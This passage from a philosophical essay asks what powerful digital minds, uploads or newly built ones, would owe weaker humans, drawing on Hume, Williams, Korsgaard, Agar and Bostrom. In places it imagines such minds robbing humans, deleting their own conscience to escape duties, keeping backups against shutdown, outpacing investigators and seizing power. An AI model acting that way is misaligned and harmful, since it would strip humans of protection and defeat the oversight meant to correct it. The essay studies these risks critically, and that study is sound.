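The conclusion changes if robbing Theo uses up more than 0.75 units, because the mind then does better by splitting the gain. Theo could acquire a right to his property by fitting a stronger lock, and lose it when somebody invented a better drill. Repeated dealings could also protect him. If cooperation brought the mind 0.25 units a year and robbery ended it, the mind would be better off by the fourth year if it had not robbed him. But this works only while Theo offers something the mind cannot get with fewer resources elsewhere. Humans might also agree to defend one another, which would make robbing any of them harder. These are good reasons for Theo to remain useful and well defended, but most people would not call something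 a right if it lasted only as long as its owner could enforce it.

### Whether justice requires usefulness

In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Buchanan, who also defended equal status for all persons, rejects the assumption behind this result. In theories of justice as reciprocity, people have claims of justice only if they can contribute to cooperation, or at least do harm by withholding it. In subject-centred theories, claims depend on features of the individual that are unrelated to their usefulness to others, such as needs.

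Buchanan also points out that whether someone can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. A man who cannot read may do his full share in a farming village but be unemployable in a city of offices. Theo could hold a job in an economy that ran at human speed, but he could not contribute if digital minds decided to run theirs 1,000 times faster. It would be strange if they could cancel their duties to him just by changing the pace of work.

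This is a strong objection to Gauthier's account of what justice is. But Gauthier also wanted to answer someone who asks why they should be just at all, and Buchanan's theory does not show that the digital mind would gain anything by being just. The theory also needs an account of which of Theo's features give him a claim, which leads back to Kantian respect and its rivals.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories confuse the question of who makes the principles of justice with the question of whom they are for. Someone who could never help make the principles may still be someone they ought to protect. She also denies that people cooperate only for advantage, since many want to live with others on just terms even when they lose something by it. This may be true of humans, but the bargainer in Gauthier's theory has no such wish, and a newly built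 mind might not have it either.

Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, uses a similar point to read Hume more charitably. Children do not make the laws, but the laws adults agree on can give them rights. The weak could therefore have rights under conventions they did not help make. Baier suggests that Hume is best read as warning that the weak cannot depend on this. On her reading, digital minds might extend their property rules to Theo, perhaps because banning all theft is simpler than specifying who may be stolen from. But he would have no assurance that they would do so or continue to do so.

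Other interpreters limit the passage to creatures very unlike us. Zagorac reports Simon Hope's suggestion that Hume wrote of another "species" because he thought no such imbalance of power could exist among humans. On that reading, justice may still protect weak humans from strong ones, but it does not protect Theo, who is dealing with something that is not human. According to Zagorac, Brian Barry observed that humans could be in the creatures' position if they met a species with far better technology, and thought Hume's theory would then suspend justice even among humans. That last claim is doubtful, because Theo and his neighbours would still benefit from a rule against stealing one another's tools as long as the newcomers left humans anything to own.

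Hume noticed that people often follow a rule from habit in cases where its original purpose no longer applies. Mara learned to keep promises among equals who could make trouble for her if she broke them. The successor might keep its promises to Theo from the same habit, although he can no longer make trouble for it. This would make it more reliable than a newly built mind that had never lived among equals. But the habit would not give the successor a reason to continue once it noticed that it gained nothing by keeping those promises.

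### Treating inferiors as one would like superiors to treat oneself

The successor may have more to fear than Theo. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge paraphrases the mathematician I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it. The Roman philosopher Seneca gave almost the same advice at least 1,900 years earlier in *On Master and Slave*, a letter to his friend Lucilius.

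Seneca gives Lucilius two reasons to treat slaves well. A master may one day be a slave himself, as happened to Hecuba, the queen of Troy, and to Plato. A slave also comes from the same stock as his master, and breathes, lives and dies as he does. The first reason appeals to the master's self-interest, but the second is moral and would still apply to a master who was certain never to become a slave.

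The successor may later face a stronger mind. In the bargaining example, the successor ends up with 0.65 units less if it spares Theo and splits the gain than if it robs him. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a stronger mind will arrive and be able to take all of the successor's roughly 1,000 units. Sparing Theo then makes up for the lost 0.65 units if it makes the stronger mind as little as 0.65 percentage points less likely to take the successor's units.

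There may be no effect, however, because the stronger mind would have to find out how the weaker one had treated Theo, and would also have to care. It might prefer to deal with minds that had seized everything they could, since those minds would have more to offer. Vinge reports that most of his friends did not believe in the rule, and admits that its payoff in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, is very hard to state.

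The rule seems even less likely to work if everyone knows which mind is strongest. That mind has nobody to fear, so it has no prudential reason to spare the second strongest. The second strongest gains nothing from the strongest by sparing the third, and so on down to Theo. This reasoning fails if no mind can be sure that it is the strongest. In the short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a superintelligence considers two civilisations a thousand light years apart. Each sees the other as it was a thousand years ago, so even the first superintelligence to awaken could not tell whether the other civilisation had already produced one, and would have to allow for that possibility.

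This uncertainty means that a stronger mind may exist, but it gives no evidence that such a mind would reward kindness to the weak. Some people argue that the stronger mind would not need to hear about Theo, because if minds that reason alike also choose alike, a mind that decides to spare the weak has evidence that stronger minds will do the same. But a mind that is certain it is the strongest faces a different choice from one that is uncertain, and nobody knows how similarly two superintelligences would reason.

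The moral version of the rule needs no stronger mind, because an imaginary one will do.

1. If a stronger mind enslaved the successor, it would wrong the successor.
2. It would do so because the successor has a life of its own to lead.
3. Theo also has a life of his own to lead.
4. So the successor would wrong Theo by enslaving him.

If the successor rejected step 2 and appealed again to its superior understanding, the stronger mind could make the same appeal against the successor. The successor would then have to explain why the line should fall just below itself.

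A sincere mind could also reject step 1. Suppose the successor would be delighted to be absorbed into something wiser. Applied literally, the rule would allow the successor to absorb Theo, who would hate that. The obvious correction is to ask how the successor would want to be treated if it had Theo's wants as well as his weakness. That gives the right answer, but it assumes that Theo's wants matter, so the rule cannot also establish that they do.

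Resentment gives the ordinary golden rule some support that the Meta-Golden Rule lacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, the "others" in "do unto others" originally meant people of one's own family, class or occupation. In such small groups, people notice and resent anyone who takes more than they give. Theo might resent the successor's conduct, but the successor need not care.

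People can also apply role reversal only partway. Seneca tells Lucilius to talk and dine with his slaves and to rebuke them with words instead of the whip. He does not tell Lucilius to free them, though he would presumably have wanted freedom in their place. He imagines trading places with a slave but does not ask whether slavery should exist. Some of Confucius's later followers similarly interpreted his version of the golden rule as giving each social rank its proper portion. A successor that followed Seneca might speak kindly to Theo on the telephone and still decide where he lives.

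### Former inferiors

The successor has an advantage over Seneca because it can remember being an ordinary human instead of having to imagine it. It may also remember being at someone else's mercy a second time, in its early days as software that the laboratory could delete.

Seneca's letter contains a warning about relying on such memories. A man once put his slave Callistus up for sale among the worthless ones. Callistus later became powerful, and Seneca saw the former master standing in line at Callistus's door and being turned away while others went in, even though Callistus knew what it was like to be the weaker party. Seneca also quotes the saying that a man has as many enemies as slaves, and adds that masters make them enemies.

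*The Shylock Syndrome* asks whether artificial persons would have reason to respect us. Shylock, the Jewish moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, gives a disturbing answer to a similar question. He lists what Jews and Christians have in common, such as bleeding when pricked, and argues that if Jews resemble Christians in everything else, they will also resemble them in taking revenge. An emulation that humans had bought and sold could make the same argument, and its likeness to us would make its resentment easier to understand.

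The argument does not justify much. If the laboratory mistreated the successor, the successor has a complaint against the laboratory and perhaps against the legislators who allowed it. Theo only lent his sister some money, and punishing him for what other humans did would repeat the kind of wrong Shylock complained about. Still, a mistreated emulation might not distinguish the humans responsible from the rest, which gives humans a prudential reason to treat emulations well while humans are still the stronger party.

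### Gratitude and family

Hume's theory leaves room for duties that do not depend on equal power. In Jonathan Bennett's modern English version of *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*, Hume lists gratitude, natural affection and humanity among the qualities that most deserve approval. These are forms of benevolence, so they could survive between Theo and the successor even if justice did not. Hume adds that the only real privilege of a high position is being able to shelter inferiors who put themselves under one's protection.

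Suppose Mara used Theo's loan to pay for the upload. Repaying the 40,000 dollars with interest settles the successor's debt, but most of us would think worse of the successor if it then ignored Theo when his house flooded. He took a risk for his sister when nobody else would. The successor's gratitude should reflect what Theo sacrificed and what his help made possible, even though 40,000 dollars is now a trivial sum to it.

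Whether the successor is Mara affects its duty of gratitude to Theo, but less than it affects the loan. If it is Mara, Theo helped it. If it is someone new, it exists because of what he did, as a child might exist because a stranger once pulled her mother out of a river. The child has some reason to be grateful, though usually less than if the stranger had acted for her sake.

The newly built mind has no such reason to be grateful to Theo, a retired man in another town who had never heard of it. It might owe its engineers something, depending on why they made it. If they wanted a companion and gave it a good life, it owes them something like what a grown child owes its parents. If they wanted a product to sell, it owes them much less.

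Family ties also distinguish the successor from the newly built mind. People generally think a sister should do more for her brother than a stranger should, even if the stranger is richer. But this partiality protects only people who have a powerful relative, so Theo's neighbour, whose family all stayed human, gets nothing from it. It can also work against Theo. If the laboratory starts a second emulation, A and B will have more in common with each other than either has with him, and each might reasonably put the other first.

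### Having once been human

Theo's neighbour would be better protected if the successor owed something to humans in general because it was once human. Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006) defends loyalty to humanity without claiming that humans are the most important creatures in the universe. Williams thought there was no cosmic point of view from which anything is important. In his view, humans matter more to us because we are human, and this is closer to loyalty than to racism. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" would be an appropriate question for a human who agreed and sided with them.

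It would make sense to ask the successor which side it is on, because it has a choice. Asking a newly built mind the same question would almost invite it to side against us. If humans can prefer humans without a cosmic justification, digital minds can prefer their own kind without one too. Williams's argument therefore gives each side a reason to favor its own members, and offers little reassurance to the weaker side.

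Former membership in a group does seem to affect what someone owes it. Many of us would think worse of an emigrant who helped bomb her home town than of a foreigner who did the same, because she would also be betraying it. But the foreigner has no right to bomb the town either, so the emigrant's history is not the reason killing the townspeople is wrong. Similarly, the successor's human past could give it additional duties to help humans, but it is not what makes harming them wrong.

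Having more duties does not make a mind more likely to fulfil them. Vinge hoped that humans would become their own successors, so that "our knowledge of our roots" would soften any injustice to those who did not change. But he also pointed out that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". These points are consistent with the ontogeny principle, which concerns only a mind's own moral status.

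### Whether these ties fade

After one calendar year at full speed, the successor has lived a thousand subjective years since the loan. Vinge thought that any mind that lives long enough would have to grow to avoid endlessly repeating itself, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have for the soul it had once been. If it felt little for its earlier self, it would probably feel even less for that self's brother.

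A duty of gratitude does not end merely because the feeling is lost or time has passed. Nobody now feels indebted to any particular person who lived a thousand years ago, but those people are dead and never knew us, whereas Theo is alive and made the loan last year. If the successor can inherit Mara's promises, it is hard to see why it could not also inherit her reasons for gratitude.

Family closeness is more likely to fade, because it depends on a shared life. In a year of ten-minute weekly calls, the successor and Theo talk for less than nine hours. For Theo this is ordinary contact with a sister who lives far away, but for the successor it is less than nine hours of his company in a thousand years. By human standards, Theo has become a stranger to the successor, and it might seem odd to say that it should still put him before everyone else.

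But the successor did not have to live that way. It could have spent the year at human speed, or slowed down for a month when Theo was ill. A woman who moves to the other side of the world and never visits can't blame the distance for becoming a stranger to her brother. Perhaps the successor, too, should have kept the relationship going before it became too weak to matter. That leaves open how much of its life it should have spent at Theo's pace, since a thousandfold difference in speed makes even a modest sacrifice seem enormous to one of them and barely noticeable to the other.

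### Power over someone who depends on you

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we owe duties to family, friends and clients largely because they are especially vulnerable to what we do. If someone's interests depend on my choices, I have a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the more power I have over them, the greater the responsibility. A mind with 1,000 units that can ruin Theo at a loss of 0.1 therefore has a very strong duty to him on Goodin's account, whereas it has none on Gauthier's, which bases duties on mutual advantage.

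If Theo depended on both the successor and the newly built mind for his heating, this duty would apply equally to both. The successor would still have some responsibilities of its own, because only it can hurt Theo by no longer calling him.

Vulnerability does not always create a duty. A café owner is vulnerable to anyone who opens a better café across the road, and a man in love is vulnerable to a refusal, but neither has a claim to be spared. Goodin's principle therefore needs an account of which interests deserve protection. A mind that thought Theo did not matter would see his weakness only as an opportunity. The principle is most useful once we have some other reason to think he matters. It then explains why the duty to protect him falls on the digital mind that controls his heating and not on one that has never dealt with his town.

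In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) asks how to protect the vulnerable without relying on goodwill. He is concerned with emulations at the mercy of humans, but his analysis applies equally well to humans at the mercy of emulations. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability: B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something needed for a good life and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. By this definition, if a digital mind runs the only power station in Theo's town, Theo is vulnerable to it every winter.

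Chomanski describes a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a person, on condition that a man named Balthasar controls a device in its body that can change its personality or kill it. He thinks that in a world where everybody always acts justly, the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept. In a world of cruel people, both would act wrongly. In the actual world, whether they act wrongly depends on the limits on Balthasar's conduct. Likewise, whether a council may let a digital mind run the power station depends on the limits on the mind's conduct, and it would be reckless to agree just because the mind had so far been kind.

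Each part of the definition suggests a way to make Theo safer. With a wood stove, he would need the power less. A contract could specify when the mind may cut him off, although somebody would have to be able to enforce it. Or the town could buy from several suppliers, which fits Chomanski's conclusion that competing centres of power protect the vulnerable better than a single authority. But he notes that more suppliers help only if they are independent of one another. Ten power stations run by copies of the same emulation might all cut Theo off at once for the same reason.

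## Whether duties survive a change in what the mind cares about

A mind that controls Theo's heating might turn it off because it had stopped caring whether he was cold. People's feelings mostly change slowly and not by choice, but a digital mind might deliberately change its own in an afternoon. Suppose the successor finds that worrying about Theo distracts it from its work, so it deletes the structures that carry Mara's affection for her brother. It still remembers the loan and the promise to telephone, but neither motivates it any longer. If premise 5 is true, it owes Theo as much as it did before the edit, assuming the edit has not turned it into someone else.

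### Having a duty, knowing it and being moved by it

A decent borrower owes money, knows that she owes it and is inclined to pay, but these three things don't always occur together. If Mara had forgotten the loan after a blow to the head, she would still have owed it, and would have paid once somebody showed her the record. If Theo had forgiven the loan, Mara might have kept paying out of gratitude although she owed nothing. The edited successor knows exactly what Mara promised but doesn't care. Paul Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* quotes Hume's remark that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it".

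The edit seems to remove only the inclination to pay. One argument, however, connects motives to duties.

1. An agent has a duty to do something only if it has a reason to do it.
2. It has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from the motives it already has, could lead it to be motivated to do it.
3. After the edit, no sound deliberation could lead the successor from its motives to helping Theo.
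4. So the successor has no duty to help Theo.

### Williams on internal reasons

Step 2 comes from Bernard Williams. In *Internal and external reasons*, he distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to act. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the act would serve some motive the person has, while on the external reading it can be true whatever the person's motives are. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would still say so after learning that enlisting would serve nothing he cares about. Williams thinks that such claims are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

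Williams argues that if family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, Owen must be able to enlist for that reason, which would then help to explain what he did. But only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally. He might be motivated if he came to believe that family honour was a reason, but his family's claim requires him to reach this belief by reasoning correctly, not just by being moved by a speech. If he could reason his way to it from his existing motives, he already had an internal reason. Otherwise, Williams sees nothing for the reasoning to start from.

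The edited successor may still have a reason not to swindle Theo, Mara's brother, even though it seems to be in Owen's position. Williams counts loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects as motives, along with ordinary desires, and imagination as part of deliberation. He also allows that people can be wrong about their own reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic may think he has a reason to drink what is in the bottle, but he has none if it is petrol. The successor could be making the opposite mistake, by overlooking a reason it has. If it deleted only its affection for Theo, it may still care about honesty, or about its history of Mara's family, and either could give it such a reason. Step 3 would then be false. To make it true, the successor would have to delete every motive from which it could reason its way to dealing honestly with Theo. Williams discusses a similar case,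 a patient who shows no interest in the medicine he needs, and says we can seldom be confident that there is no such motive.

If the edit is that thorough, Williams would say that the successor has no reason to help Theo and that calling the successor irrational is "bluff". He would still let us call it cruel or selfish. He also declines to assume that what someone ought to do is the same as what she has a reason to do, so he does not assert step 1. One can therefore accept his account of reasons and still hold that the successor owes the money. Courts treat debts in roughly this way, since a judge does not ask whether repayment would serve any of the borrower's motives, though it does sound odd to say that someone has a duty but no reason to fulfil it.

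### Replies to Williams

Anyone who wants to keep step 1 has to challenge step 2. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant thought that knowing that an act is right is enough to give someone a reason to do it. Korsgaard defends this approach in *Skepticism about practical reason*, and Russell sets out her reply to Williams. She agrees that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational. Rage, grief and illness can all prevent someone from acting on a reason. A man with toothache may want relief, know that a dentist would provide it, and still not go. If his lack of motivation showed that he had no reason to go, we could not call him irrational. Korsgaard also thinks Williams assumes, without argument, that a person's motives include only ends and desires. They might also include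 a capacity to be moved by reason itself, which every rational being would have.

On this view, the edit is like an illness that can stop a reason from motivating the successor without removing the reason. As long as the successor remains rational, it has a reason to pay Theo. But this follows only if reason requires people to pay their debts regardless of what they want, which Korsgaard does not try to prove in her reply. She claims only that doubts about how reason could motivate us add nothing to doubts about whether it requires anything.

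Russell thinks Korsgaard has not shown even this. She points out that nobody demands a special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument, and she thinks acting on reasons needs none either. Russell replies that actions, unlike beliefs, have to set a body in motion. He compares reasons to flames. Dampness may explain why a flame fails to light something, but it does not explain how flames make anything burn.

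Engineers might be able to look for the mechanism in an emulation. Suppose they found that the successor drew all the right conclusions about Theo, but that nothing connected those conclusions to what it did. This finding would not show whether the successor had failed to be rational, as Korsgaard could say, or had reasoned perfectly and lacked a desire, as a follower of Hume could say.

Michael Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, keeps more of Williams's account. He thinks that what we have reason to do depends on what an idealised self, whose desires met all the requirements of reason, would want us to do as we actually are. Suppose the successor loses its temper whenever Theo reminisces. Its idealised self would be patient enough to stay on the line, but might advise the actual successor to hang up and ring again tomorrow. Smith thinks we have reason to do what our idealised self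 would advise, even when it would act differently itself.

Williams allowed that people's idealised desires might differ. Smith replies that they would then be too arbitrary to justify anything, so there are reasons only if everyone's idealised desires would converge. If he is right, the edit does not change what the successor has reason to do, because its idealised self would want what Mara's would have wanted. If that includes repaying loans, the successor has a reason to repay, and it would be incoherent if it believed this but felt no inclination to pay. Smith admits that idealised desires might not converge on anything. In that case there are no such reasons, and the edit did not remove one because Mara never had one.

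### Deleting a motive to escape a duty

Whichever theory of reasons is right, it is hard to believe that the successor could release itself from its duty to Theo by deleting a motive. Normally only Theo can waive his claim. If deleting a motive also ended the duty, it would be as easy a way to escape a debt as speeding oneself up.

The successor also decided on the edit while it still cared. It knew that the edit would stop it from helping Theo, so even on Williams's account it had a reason not to go ahead. A man who has promised to drive his friend to hospital at six and gets drunk at five ought not to drive, but he has wronged his friend by drinking and should pay for a taxi. Similarly, a very drastic edit might leave the successor unable to respond to any moral consideration, in which case it might no longer be a moral agent and so have no duties. Theo could still complain about the edit,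 and a court could still give him the money. If the successor wanted to treat him fairly, it would arrange the repayments before editing its motives.

Some edits are harmless or even beneficial. Mara might have been glad to lose a craving for alcohol, and losing it could have made her more reliable. If the engineers delete the successor's affection by mistake, the successor is not to blame for its indifference, but it still owes 40,000 dollars.

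The telephone calls are harder, because Theo wanted to hear from a sister who cared about him. People cannot usually revive a lost affection by deciding to, so we are slow to blame them for losing it. But the successor may have kept a copy of what it deleted, and if so, Theo could reasonably ask it to restore its affection, perhaps for only ten minutes a week. He probably has no right to this, since we do not normally think one person may dictate what another feels. If the successor refuses, though, it cannot excuse itself by saying it is unable to care.

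### Whether wiser minds would know better what they owe

The successor might instead describe the edit as correcting a mistake, saying that after centuries of thought it had discovered that it never owed Theo anything and had removed the feeling that it did. Agar gives some reason to take this seriously. He argues that we should defer to sincere and cognitively superior beings about moral status, much as moderately talented students of mathematics defer to better mathematicians. He finds it absurd that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but believes it because people who are better at mathematics say so. He relies on Smith's view that moral truths are what we would accept if we were ideally rational and informed. Agar thinks enhanced minds would fall short of this ideal but come closer to it than we do, so their conclusions would be more likely to be right.

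David Wasserman objects that Agar treats moral truths as if experts could work them out by reasoning, like mathematical truths, which he considers an extreme view even for someone who believes in moral truths. He points out that Smith appeals only to the gradual agreement people have reached on issues such as slavery, democracy and women's rights. Enslaved people, workers and women did much of the arguing that led to that agreement, often against people with far more education, rather than leaving experts to work out the answers.

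In Agar's own example, a student can check that 0.999... equals 1, because one third is 0.333..., and three times that is both 1 and 0.999... But if the reasoning of enhanced minds is as far beyond us as Agar thinks, Theo might have to accept that he counts for less without being able to check any of the steps. Mathematicians also have nothing to gain from their answer, whereas the successor benefits if it owes humans less, and people often sincerely believe what suits them. Theo would have more reason to trust a superior mind if it concluded that it owed humans more than it had thought.

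Theo can also appeal to Smith's theory. If moral truths are what all ideally rational beings would accept, an ideally rational Theo would accept them too, so the successor cannot establish a moral truth by persuading only minds like itself. Theo can still defer to the successor about facts, including morally relevant ones, such as how badly a new dam would affect his neighbours.

### Intelligence and goals

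A mind might judge perfectly what it owes and still not do it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a mind could excel at all of these while wanting only to make paperclips.

If the thesis is true, making a mind more intelligent does not guarantee that it will be kinder. But the thesis concerns which minds are possible, so some goals could still be much more likely than others. It also does not imply that the paperclip maker would have no duties. Korsgaard could accept the thesis and still call the paperclip maker highly intelligent but irrational, because she thinks rationality requires more than skill at getting what one wants.

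In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), Tim Mulgan traces the disagreement to Hume and Kant. Followers of Hume think that learning more can show an agent how to satisfy its desires but should not change them. Followers of Kant, as Mulgan describes them, think that only some things are worth wanting, so the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more. Mulgan finds Hume's side reasonable for minds that might begin as programs for winning chess games or exploiting stock markets. A machine could also be extremely effective without being a rational agent in Kant's sense. But he argues that a mind could reliably benefit us only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals that can be thwarted. It would therefore have to be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents.

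This might be bad for Theo. Every rational agent wants knowledge, and Mulgan imagines superintelligences that try to understand the universe and discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Minds we had designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set us aside, and we could end up worse off than if we had left their desires alone. This is speculation, but it shows that greater understanding could improve a mind's values without making it safer for humans.

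Steve Petersen is more hopeful. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), he argues that designers could not fully specify a complex goal in advance, so a superintelligence with complex goals would have to learn them, and in effect reason about what its own goals were. He thinks this reasoning could turn out to be ethical, because there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, and a superintelligence would see this especially clearly. The argument is somewhat persuasive for the successor. In a thousand subjective years, its later self may have little more in common with it than Theo does. If it plans for that self's sake, it might wonder why it should ignore Theo. But two things can differ greatly without a sharp line between them, and the successor's later self will at least inherit its projects. Petersen's argument also does not apply to a mind whose goal is too simple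 to need interpreting.

### Why a human past is weak assurance

A mind can have human desires without caring about other people, so the successor isn't necessarily safer than a paperclip maker just because it began with human values. Mara wanted comfort, security and respect for herself, and loved a few people. Most people with similar motives behave tolerably well among others of similar strength, but even then it takes locks and police to restrain them.

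Uploading would preserve these motives while removing much of what restrains them. The successor could think 1,000 times faster than the detectives investigating it, keep backups in case somebody shut it down, and make copies that cooperated more closely than any human gang. Giving it everything it wanted for itself, such as a virtual palace, might be easy but might not help, because people who seek power usually also want others to obey them, and those who have made enemies by taking power may be afraid to give it up. Other uploads would be in danger too. If several of them competed to enlarge themselves, the winner might be the one with the fewest scruples, and it could rule the rest as easily as it ruled Theo.

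The history of dictators only partly supports this worry, because people who seize power are probably not typical. Mara, who borrowed money from her brother and meant to pay it back, may be much better than they are. But she never had anything like the successor's power, so we can infer little from her good record among equals about how the successor would behave.

Human motives also stop protecting others once the mind deletes them. A mind that can delete its love for its brother can delete the rest of its conscience, perhaps starting with the part that would object to the change. Anyone who relied on the successor's human character would therefore need some control over its editing, such as a rule that an independent body must approve any change to its motives. This would be a serious intrusion, though easier to defend if Mara had agreed to it before the upload.

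### Minds designed to protect humans

The makers of a new mind choose its motives from the start. They could therefore create the digital majority that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, whose members want to preserve humans' share of resources.

To judge whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent in this way, Shulman and Bostrom compare them with children. Parents teach their children to respect their elders through education, discussion and scolding, and few people object. Producing respectful children by genetic engineering would be more controversial, even if it were safe and available to everyone, because it would bypass the child's own mind and will. Shulman and Bostrom see two important differences with digital minds. First, parents can leave their child's genes alone, but programmers may have to give a digital mind some preferences, so it seems reasonable to choose ones with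 good consequences. Second, an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflicted with the engineered one, and might sacrifice too much out of guilt, whereas engineers could perhaps make a digital mind more unified, or give it a concern for humans that did not interfere with its other activities.

Programmers have to choose what a mind cares about because there is no default, but this does not entitle them to choose in their own favour. Similarly, a guardian who has to invest an orphan's money may not put it all into his own business. Inner unity would spare the mind some suffering, but it would also remove a sign that something may be wrong. Suppose engineers build a mind that is delighted to work for Theo's town without rest and to be deleted when the work is done. Its delight is no evidence that the terms are fair, because the engineers could have made it equally delighted with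 any other terms.

Consent normally protects people by allowing them to refuse. Engineers who design a mind to agree remove that protection and in effect give themselves permission. The mind's agreement does not make unfair terms acceptable. If the terms are fair, perhaps because the mind keeps most of the town's wealth and leaves Theo his house, its agreement only makes them more stable.

Consent can count even if somebody else shaped the preferences behind it. Mara did not choose the upbringing that made her honest about money, and her promise to Theo still bound her. But she could ask whether her parents had been right about honesty, and nobody had raised her to accept whatever Theo proposed. A designed mind's consent should likewise count for more if the mind knows why its makers gave it its preferences, can consider the case against those preferences and can change its mind. But Theo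 can rely less on a mind that is free to reconsider.

Williams thought we have reason to encourage a sense of fairness in people. It may be better to give new minds this sense than a fixed loyalty to human privileges. Fair-minded digital citizens would probably let Theo keep his house, but if humans had reserved 10 per cent of all accessible resources for themselves, the digital citizens might tell him that share was too large.
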